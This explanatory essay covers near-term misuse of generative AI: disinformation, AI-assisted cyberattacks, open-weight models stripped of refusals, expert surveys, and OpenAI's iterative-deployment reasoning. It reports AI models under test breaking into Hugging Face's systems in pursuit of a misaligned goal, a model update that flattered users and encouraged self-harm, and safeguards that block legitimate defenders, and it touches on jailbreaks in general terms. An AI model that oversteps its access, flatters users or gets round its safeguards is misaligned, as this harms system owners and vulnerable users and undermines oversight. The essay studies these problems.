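# Near-term misuse of generative AI: disinformation, cyberattacks and actors without safety limits

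## The three worries and how people get access to AI models

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Developers train them on very large collections of such material, and a single model can then draft a letter, explain a contract or write a small program. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022, and within a few months it had 100 million monthly users. On 15 March 2023, the week OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave ABC News an interview about what the technology might do to society.

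Sam Altman named three dangers in his ABC interview, according to Good Morning America's written account, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). He was "particularly worried" that people would use the models for "large-scale disinformation". He also said the models were getting better at writing code, so people could use them for "offensive cyberattacks". Finally, he expected other developers to leave off some of the "safety limits" that OpenAI applied. He said society had "a limited amount of time" to work out how to react to this and regulate it, but did not say how long. He also defended iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each before the next.

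All three dangers come from what people do with AI. Altman told ABC that he did not share the popular fear of AI that makes its own plans, because the model "waits for someone to give it an input", but he was worried about who would be giving that input.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines "malicious use" in nearly the same way. It lists malicious use alongside malfunctions, in which a system does not work as its developer or user intended, and systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy.

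One false claim can illustrate all of these. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that the tap water in a small town contains lead. That is a fault of the model, which Altman called the "hallucinations problem". A resident who believes the answer and repeats it to her neighbours does harm by accident. A man with a grudge against the water company misuses the chatbot if he has it write twenty versions of a claim he knows is false. If the townspeople gradually stop believing any notice about their water because so much of what they read is machine-made junk, that is a slow social effect that nobody intended. The developer can reduce the model's fault with better training, but the man with the grudge will look for another tool.

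Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them by who causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it arises before or after the AI is released. They list inadvertent falsehoods under misinformation, and deliberate campaigns under malicious actors, along with cyberattacks and fraud. The categories are not always easy to separate. For 21% of the risks they coded, the source document either left the cause unclear or attributed it to people and AI acting together.

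That softness matters more than it did in 2023, because Altman's picture of a tool that waits for input is now less accurate. In the summer of 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), an independent scientific panel attributed the breach to a misaligned goal (one that the developer did not intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. No malicious user directed the attack, so it was a fault of the system and not misuse, although the distinction may matter little to the victim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

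### Terms for the first two worries

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, like the twenty posts about lead. Misinformation is a broader term that also includes such content when it is shared in good faith, as when the neighbour passed the claim on. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or behaviour that usually hides who is behind it. For example, a builder might pay a firm to run forty accounts that pose as local parents in favour of a new road. Even if every post about the road were true, the builder would still be deceiving readers about who was behind them.

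In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. For example, if an online shop's website doesn't check who is asking for an invoice, that flaw is a vulnerability, and a working method for collecting other people's invoices is an exploit. Finding the flaw helps the shop as much as the thief, because the shop can then fix it, so an AI model's ability to find flaws is useful for both defence and attack.

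An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, with chatbots, which respond to questions and instructions. If a user wants a cheap trip to Lisbon, a chatbot suggests some airlines, while an agent compares the fares, fills in the form and pays. The difference is large for cyberattacks. In 2023, Altman was talking about models that write code for a person to use. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

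### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers. Users send it requests and receive answers through an app or through a programming interface that other software can call. ChatGPT works this way. The developer of an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Bengio and colleagues divide access into seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to releases that include the training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats access as a spectrum. For misuse, the most important distinction is whether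 outsiders can download the weights.

Before that point, the developer still has some control over the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do: check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its rules, and repair or withdraw the model. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A website can remove an open-weight model, which hinders casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it.

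The same loss of control also makes open weights useful. Researchers can examine a strong model without asking its developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues add that small groups can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect, and that people with sensitive records can keep them on their own machines. Open-weight models are free to download, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), serving and adapting the largest ones takes enough expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This eases the worry about lone swindlers more than the worry about states. The reassurance may also be temporary. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an ability that a company restricts today may soon be available to download.

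### What each safeguard can stop

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. Developers use several layers of them because one may work where another fails. The table lists the main layers and what happens to each once a user has downloaded the weights.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The model's learning much about a dangerous subject at all | Still there, and comparatively hard to undo |
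| Trained refusals | Help with plainly harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions | Users can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Harmful exchanges that the model itself would let through | Users can switch them off |
| Account monitoring | Patterns that no single request reveals, such as one customer ordering thousands of similar pleas for money | Gone |
| Bans, and stricter limits for suspicious accounts | Further use by people whom the developer has noticed | Gone |
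| Vetted access | Use of the strongest abilities by people who have not shown who they are and what they want them for | Gone |
| Repair and withdrawal | Continued use of a version that proved dangerous | Old copies stay in use |

Filtering the training data is the safeguard that holds up best after a model is downloaded, but it may be the least useful against Altman's first two worries. Casper and colleagues report that it can markedly reduce a model's capacity to provide information about dangerous biology. They leave open whether it can work for abilities that have both harmful and beneficial uses, such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Disinformation looks even harder to prevent this way because it requires fluent writing, which is most of what people want from a language model.

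Refusals have a similar weakness. A request for bomb-making instructions is obviously dangerous, but a request for a friendly post about a new road reads the same whether it comes from a parent or from the firm with forty accounts. To catch the firm, the developer has to rely on monitoring, which can show that one customer is behind all forty accounts.

Even where refusals suit the problem, models don't always refuse when they should. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which are inputs meant to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to deal with. If a filter caught nine in ten of those, fewer than one in a hundred of the original requests would get through. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the layers fail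 independently, and a request that looks innocent to the model may well look innocent to the filter. Tighter settings can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including by people defending computer systems.

### Uplift, and why a hundred times the output need not do a hundred times the harm

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. A fraudster who writes 50 messages a day by hand might send 5,000 with AI. Output rises a hundredfold, but the harm depends on what happens to the messages afterwards.

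Suppose a fraudster writes 50 messages a day by hand and one in 500 succeeds, which makes one victim every ten days. At the same success rate, 5,000 messages a day would produce ten victims a day. But mail and phone companies block many messages sent in bulk, so say 1,000 arrive. The fraudster is also choosing targets less carefully, and more people have heard about the scam, so say one in 1,000 of those succeeds. That makes one victim a day, ten times as many as before. If the fraudster must still personally talk each victim through the payment, and can manage only one every two days, completed thefts rise fivefold.

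These numbers are invented, but the bottlenecks are real. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about political persuasion, noting that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it and that readers who meet competing views may be harder to move. But AI can also remove bottlenecks. A model that also handles the conversations would remove the last one in the example, and a model that writes more convincing messages would raise the success rate. Harm could then, in principle, grow faster than output. We can't tell from the number of messages which of these has happened, and a fivefold rise in theft is serious in any case.

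The comparison also needs to account for what people could do with existing tools. Bulk-mailing software could already send 5,000 copies of one message, so for a fraudster who had it, AI adds only the benefit of making those messages different. Researchers measure this kind of gain with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with, for example, an ordinary internet connection. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related measure, marginal risk, for developers about to release a model. It is how much the release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can compound into a large one.

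### Two senses of the third worry

Altman's remark about people who leave off the safety limits most naturally refers to other developers. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers working on ChatGPT-like…*, read it as a warning about rival companies that might care less than OpenAI about such limits. In the same interview, Altman also said that OpenAI worried "a lot about authoritarian governments developing this" (Fortune, 2023).

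People can also avoid safety limits without building their own model, by getting around the limits a developer has applied. They can jailbreak a hosted model or, if the weights are open, alter a downloaded copy. This problem is separate from that of a careless rival developer. Even if OpenAI perfected its own safeguards, the rival would be as dangerous as before. A law requiring every developer to apply safeguards would address the rival, but users would still look for ways around them.

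One case involves both bypassing a developer's limits and using a model without them. Someone who removes the refusals from another developer's open-weight model and publishes the result has bypassed that developer's limits, but people who download the altered version get a model that already lacks those refusals.

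## Surveys and company policies: which harms are named most often

Sam Altman spoke for one company in one interview, but four research teams have since surveyed AI researchers, specialists in AI risk and US security officials about the harms of AI. Disinformation ranks at or near the top every time. Cyberattacks are harder to rank because most of the teams included them in a wider category, and which of the two ranks higher depends a good deal on how each team asked the question.

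### What AI researchers worry about

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About half of them (1,345) rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The largest share, 86%, thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

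These percentages are high partly because respondents could mark deepfakes as an extreme concern and do the same for the other ten scenarios. Even the lowest-rated scenario got more than 30%. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and we can't tell which from their data. The 73% is weak evidence of concern about hacking, since the example of a powerful tool that respondents saw was an engineered biological virus.

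Results from a team at University College London (UCL) came closer to Altman's list. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) analysed answers given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers. The first results had come out a year before the paper, in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). One question offered a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, taken from a 2023 survey of the British public. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% of researchers selected misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% less social contact.

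The British public had the same top three. Perhaps these harms are obvious to everyone. Or perhaps AI researchers answer questions about society much as other people who follow the news do, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't teach them how voters respond to propaganda.

The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Security accounted for 1.2% and fraud for 0.9%. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their sample answer, about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, seems to describe deliberate misuse.

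When shown a list, 59% of these researchers ticked cybercrime, but only about one in eighty mentioned security unprompted. Some of those who wrote about bad actors no doubt had hackers in mind, which would narrow the gap a little. The gap is mostly due to the question format, since people tick the harms they recognise as real on a list but answer an open question with the one most on their minds.

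O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that only 3% named existential risk in the written answers, meaning the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or do comparable permanent damage. They present this as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, however, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These findings are compatible, because a person can think there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news, which she is nearly certain of and sees every day. The 3% also depends on how the answers were sorted, since worries about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control went into a separate category, with 4.0%.

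Most people contacted for the two surveys did not respond. Grace and colleagues heard from 15% of those they contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL wrote to 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the questionnaire, but only 4,260, or about 4%, gave usable answers. A low response rate biases the results if those who answer think differently from those who don't. People with strong feelings about AI's effects on society seem more likely to spend time on such a survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some bias of this kind. Of their respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about the views of researchers inside the companies that build the strongest models.

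### Risk specialists and security officials

A Delphi study questions a smaller group of experts several times to get more information from each of them. The experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, and each expert may revise. Suppose a panellist gives "weapons and cyberattacks" a low rating because she is thinking only of malware. In the next round she reads a colleague's comment about nerve agents, realises that the category is wider than she thought, and raises her rating. Another panellist reads the same comment and leaves his rating unchanged. Disagreement that remains after several rounds is less likely to come from misreading, and anonymity makes it easier to keep disagreeing with a famous expert.

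*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from MIT and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts rated 24 categories of AI risk. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The categories came from Slattery and colleagues' repository of AI risks.

In one question, every expert chose the three categories that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each category 12.5%, so even the top category got only about twice the result expected by chance, and the answers showed no consensus for a company or government to act on.

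The experts also estimated how severe each harm would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, but only in the fields they knew. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 and false information 3.44, a difference too small to be meaningful. They also estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Assuming nobody takes new measures against AI risks, the average estimate was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information, although the margins of error overlap.

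MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "false information" as only what AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, so that second figure refers to a fault rather than misuse. Deliberate disinformation campaigns are in another category, together with surveillance and censorship.

This study is also the only one of the four with a category close to Altman's third worry. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers and states that race to deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest severity, at 3.49. The experts estimated a 16.6% probability of a catastrophe from it, falling to 7% if companies and governments took pragmatic measures. That was one of the largest drops in the study. The experts seem to have considered the problem serious but fairly tractable.

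Everyone on the panel had worked on AI risk or published about it, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues concede that such a panel may be more worried than experts in general. They also cite research in which specialists rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. The catastrophe estimates are therefore best read as a measure of how alarmed the field is.

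*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents ranked what they saw as the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people's gradual surrender of decisions to AI were each in the top three for 39%.

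The top-ranked harms overlap. A hostile state that uses AI to flood a country with propaganda is engaged in both adversarial misuse and automated disinformation, so the broader label was bound to rank high. The team found its respondents through professional networks, paid them $150 each and showed everyone the answers in the same order, which may have favoured whichever came first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on threats from advanced AI, supported the work. Tkeshelashvili is also one of the many co-authors of the Delphi study.

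In their more detailed answers on information warfare, the practitioners' top concern was AI systems that run and adapt influence campaigns faster than anyone can counter them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 42 respondents completed the section on cybersecurity. Of these, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence, but 57% thought it would favour attackers in the near term. Tkeshelashvili noted that the survey closed before the summer's incidents, in which AI models under test broke into real systems, and that these would surely have influenced the answers.

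Many experts now name biological weapons first among catastrophic kinds of misuse. Of the 25 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons who answered the institute's questions on the subject, 64% were highly concerned about AI's effect on biological research that can be used for good or harm, compared with 41% for chemistry.

### Has cyber overtaken disinformation?

In order of date, the surveys seem to tell a simple story: disinformation led until 2024, and then weapons and cyberattacks passed it.

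| Who answered, and when | Task | False content | Nearest item to cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Rate the concern that 11 scenarios deserve over thirty years | 86% | 73% (dangerous groups making powerful tools) |
| AI researchers, summer 2024 | Tick possible harms on a list | 77% | 59% (cybercrime) |
| The same researchers | Write down the one greatest worry | 8.8% (misinformation) | 1.2% (security) |
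| AI risk specialists, autumn 2025 | Choose three of 24 risks for the next five years | 22.1% (disinformation, surveillance and influence) | 26.8% (weapons and cyberattacks) |
| US security practitioners, spring and summer 2026 | Rank the three greatest threats to US national security | 51% | 72% (adversarial misuse, including biological and cyber weapons) |

The order of the harms reverses between 2024 and 2025, but this could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because the surveys also changed. The earlier respondents build or study AI, while the later ones study risks professionally. The task changed too. Respondents who rate or tick items can mark every harm that seems real, whereas those with only three choices may save them for the worst outcomes. The two later surveys also put cyberattacks and biological weapons under one label.

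The Delphi categories can even support the opposite ranking. Experts worried about false content could choose disinformation and influence (22.1%) or "loss of consensus reality" (21.6%), which covers AI-generated misinformation that leaves people without a shared picture of the facts. The share who chose at least one could be anywhere from about 22%, if the same people chose both, to almost 44%, if nobody did, which would be well ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. The published percentages don't show how many experts chose both. Worry about hacking is similarly split across categories, because "dangerous capabilities" also includes attacks on computer systems.

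The different time horizons probably don't explain the reversal. False information ranked first over thirty years and weapons ranked first over five, although a longer horizon should favour harms that need technology nobody has built yet, and a shorter one should favour harms already under way.

Small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do this for every *occupation*. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since wording can shift a forecast by 69 years, a gap of five percentage points between two differently worded categories is weak evidence of a real difference.

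Measuring whether worry has grown requires asking similar groups the same question at different times. Grace and colleagues did this for their forecasts, and the predicted date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. None of the four surveys makes such a comparison for cyberattacks and disinformation. Worry about cyberattacks may well have grown, since models have become much better at hacking, but these surveys can't show that it has.

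### What companies test for before release

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider most dangerous, how they will test for them, and what safeguards they will then require. These frameworks are a useful comparison with the surveys because a company that lists a danger has to test for it and may have to delay a product, whereas survey respondents can say they worry about many dangers without having to act on any of them.

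OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to improve itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the framework, in its upcoming model Astra. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that could automate AI research, and the company monitored hacking without setting a threshold for it. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and loss of control, and added harmful manipulation.

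Disinformation, the harm that AI researchers selected most often, is therefore missing from OpenAI's list. Until April 2025 the list covered it in effect, because OpenAI tracked persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do, and tested for it before release. A model reached the critical level only if it could create content that would get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI then removed the category without moving it to the second tier of "research categories", which includes nuclear and radiological risks.

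According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The framework covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI judged that persuasion does not fit this definition.

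OpenAI's definition measures severity in casualties and dollars, and a lost election or a decade of growing distrust has no obvious figure for either. Saeri and colleagues put the collapse of democracy on the same level as a million deaths, so their experts could rate an attack on politics as a catastrophe in its own right. The removal seems fairly natural under OpenAI's definition, but not to anyone who thinks damage to public life can be severe in itself. The definition also explains why a harm can top a survey and be absent from a framework, since people may worry about something mainly because it is common rather than severe.

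In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change "a mistake" because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was pursuing revenue with little regard for society. Courtney Radsch, who works on technology policy at several think tanks, objected in the same article that the danger depends on the audience, and that persuasion might be far more harmful to children or people living under authoritarian governments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed that many problems of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but he did not think this relieved the company of responsibility.

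A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion is indeed harder to test than hacking. Testers can see whether a model has broken into a practice computer, but how well it persuades paid volunteers in a laboratory may not predict how well it persuades the public. Strangers may scroll past posts that won over the volunteers, or believe articles that the volunteers didn't once a forged local newspaper carries them.

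Still, that persuasion is hard to test is a better reason to draw cautious conclusions than to skip testing. Researchers do measure persuasion in experiments, and OpenAI had been assessing it until then. A rough pre-release result could at least have shown whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last.

Terms of service and investigations also do little to prevent misuse once someone has downloaded an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Testing before release matters more for these models because the developer has few ways to respond to problems it discovers later.

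OpenAI has not dropped the subject entirely, since the contents of its later *Frontier Governance Framework* list "harmful manipulation" next to loss of control. OpenAI was also not alone in loosening its approach in the spring of 2025. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI law had turned mandatory tests for disinformation risks into a voluntary consideration.

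The April 2025 update also addressed Altman's third worry, developers without safety limits. OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company thus reserved the right to relax its own limits in response to the kind of developer Altman had warned about two years earlier. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that the sentence pointed to a race to the bottom. Holding back can still limit harm after a rival has released a comparably dangerous model, because a second model can be cheaper, easier to use or better at the dangerous task. A company might argue that holding back alone achieves little at that point, but this is true only if its own release would add little to the harm.

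## The argument for releasing AI models in steps

If a company expects people to use its models for propaganda and hacking, the obvious precaution is to keep the models to itself. OpenAI has mostly released them, and has defended this as the safer course. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman recalled that iterative deployment was "quite controversial at the time" and called it one of the company's best decisions. OpenAI's reasons are spread over several texts from 2022 to 2026. Together they make an argument with five premises:

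1. Developers cannot foresee all misuse in a laboratory.
2. Use in the world reveals misuse while the stakes are still low.
3. Society needs time and first-hand experience to adapt.
4. Capability grows in small steps, so lessons from one model carry over to the next.
5. Other developers will build such models anyway.

According to this argument, a developer should release each new model with safeguards and learn from it before releasing the next, rather than work in private for years and then release a far stronger one.

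Releasing models in steps is supposed to teach the developer and the public about two of Altman's worries, disinformation and cyberattacks. His other worry, developers without safety limits, is the reason for not waiting. If such developers will soon offer equally capable models, a careful company that holds its own back misses those lessons and does little to improve safety.

The first four premises favour small steps over one large leap, but they give no reason to take those steps quickly. Only the claim about other developers does, so much of the dispute depends on how soon those developers would catch up.

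### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave the basic reason for not relying on tests alone: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company said it could not predict every good use or every abuse of its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) later reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

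That episode supports the claim that tests miss things, but it is weaker support for public release, because OpenAI found these failures before releasing the model to the public. They were faults in the model, which employees can run into during ordinary work. Employees are much less likely to discover how a fraud ring would use the model, because they don't use it for fraud.

The idea of learning while the stakes are low comes from OpenAI's 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy less powerful versions first so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". By August 2026 the low-stakes period looked shorter, because if a model can do serious damage during testing, the stakes are already high before release. After its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing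 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening safeguards at all stages of training.

OpenAI also argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) extended this into a principle he called resilience. He wrote that as models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He described this as "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment" and added that it was not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

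OpenAI stated the premise about small steps most clearly in *How we think about safety and alignment*, in early 2025. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the best preparation for the next system is to study the current one. But OpenAI also warned that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It referred to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" and called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This suggests that OpenAI was not sure the lessons from one model would carry over to the next.

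The last premise has the weakest support in the texts. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. That doesn't show that a year's delay would be useless, and OpenAI wrote in the same statement that slowing down at critical moments might be important to give society time. The argument depends on the stronger claim that others will catch up soon. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this claim. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used.

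In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a newer version of the premise. He wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against other AI, but warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is mainly about training, and a company could train a defensive model without releasing it to the public.

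### What OpenAI learned from its first two years

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers and researchers in June 2020 through a programming interface. It began with a small group of users and limited how much they could do. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the results, which remain the company's best evidence that laboratories miss some problems.

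Before the release, OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations. It designed its rules and monitoring mainly for dangers that it and other researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content and, with its coding model Codex, malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI either had not anticipated these uses or had not expected them to be so common.

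OpenAI also capped the length of the model's answers, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tested longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts which draw attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. This is a small but convincing case for learning from use, since the cap was a sensible guess and OpenAI learned that it did little only by letting some customers work without it.

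The findings are weaker evidence about how common influence operations were. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and someone who repeatedly advertises the same pills is easier to detect than a competent propagandist who asks for ordinary-sounding posts. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing. It also gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, though it said it was exploring ways to share such statistics.

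GPT-3's release was also slower than later ones. OpenAI removed the waiting list only once it felt more confident that it could catch misuse. Its good experience with a waiting list doesn't show that launching a model to millions of people in a week would be as instructive or as safe.

### What it takes for a society to adapt

Giving society time helps only if people use it to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given set of AI capabilities at a given level of spread. For example, a bank can teach its staff to call customers back before moving money, which works whatever model a swindler has. Training a model to refuse requests falls outside the definition because it changes the capability.

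"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three types by where it interrupts harm. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For election manipulation, avoidance might mean criminal penalties or checks that a social media account belongs to a human. Defence might mean labels showing where a photograph came from, and in an extreme case the remedy would be to rerun the election. When attackers threaten a hospital's power supply, avoidance includes international agreements to prosecute them, defence includes using AI to find and repair software flaws, and a backup generator is a remedy.

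People must first identify and assess a risk, then find and compare responses, and then institutions must carry one out and measure whether it helped. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience. They point out that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm. An extra year before a release therefore helps only if people use it to do this work.

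On this account, releases help mostly by supplying information, but forecasts and pre-release tests can also supply it and prompt work on defences. Bernardi and colleagues note that two US research agencies funded work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. Experience matters more for defences that depend on ordinary people, who may not suspect that a voice on the telephone is cloned until they have heard of voice cloning.

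In September 2026, after nearly four years of public chatbots, Pachocki wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reported. He was thinking of AI that speeds up AI research rather than of scams, and a defender of iterative deployment could answer that people would be even less prepared without it. Still, the policy was supposed to give society time to adapt, and even a gradual release schedule can be too fast for that.

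### Objections and replies

**The public bears the risk.** In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared OpenAI to a drug company. Before general sale, drug makers must test a medicine on volunteers who have given informed consent and show that it is safe and effective. Mizrahi wanted the same for AI, and thought that gradual release did not by itself fix a product's known problems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

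OpenAI can reply that it does test its models first, and it spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. It can also say that a trial with volunteers would miss most misuse, because volunteers can report that a chatbot upset them, but scammers wouldn't tell researchers what they plan to do with it. This seems right to me about detection, but it doesn't settle the question of consent. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written with a chatbot never agreed to the experiment, and may never have used a chatbot herself. That is a good reason for someone other than the seller to judge whether the testing was enough.

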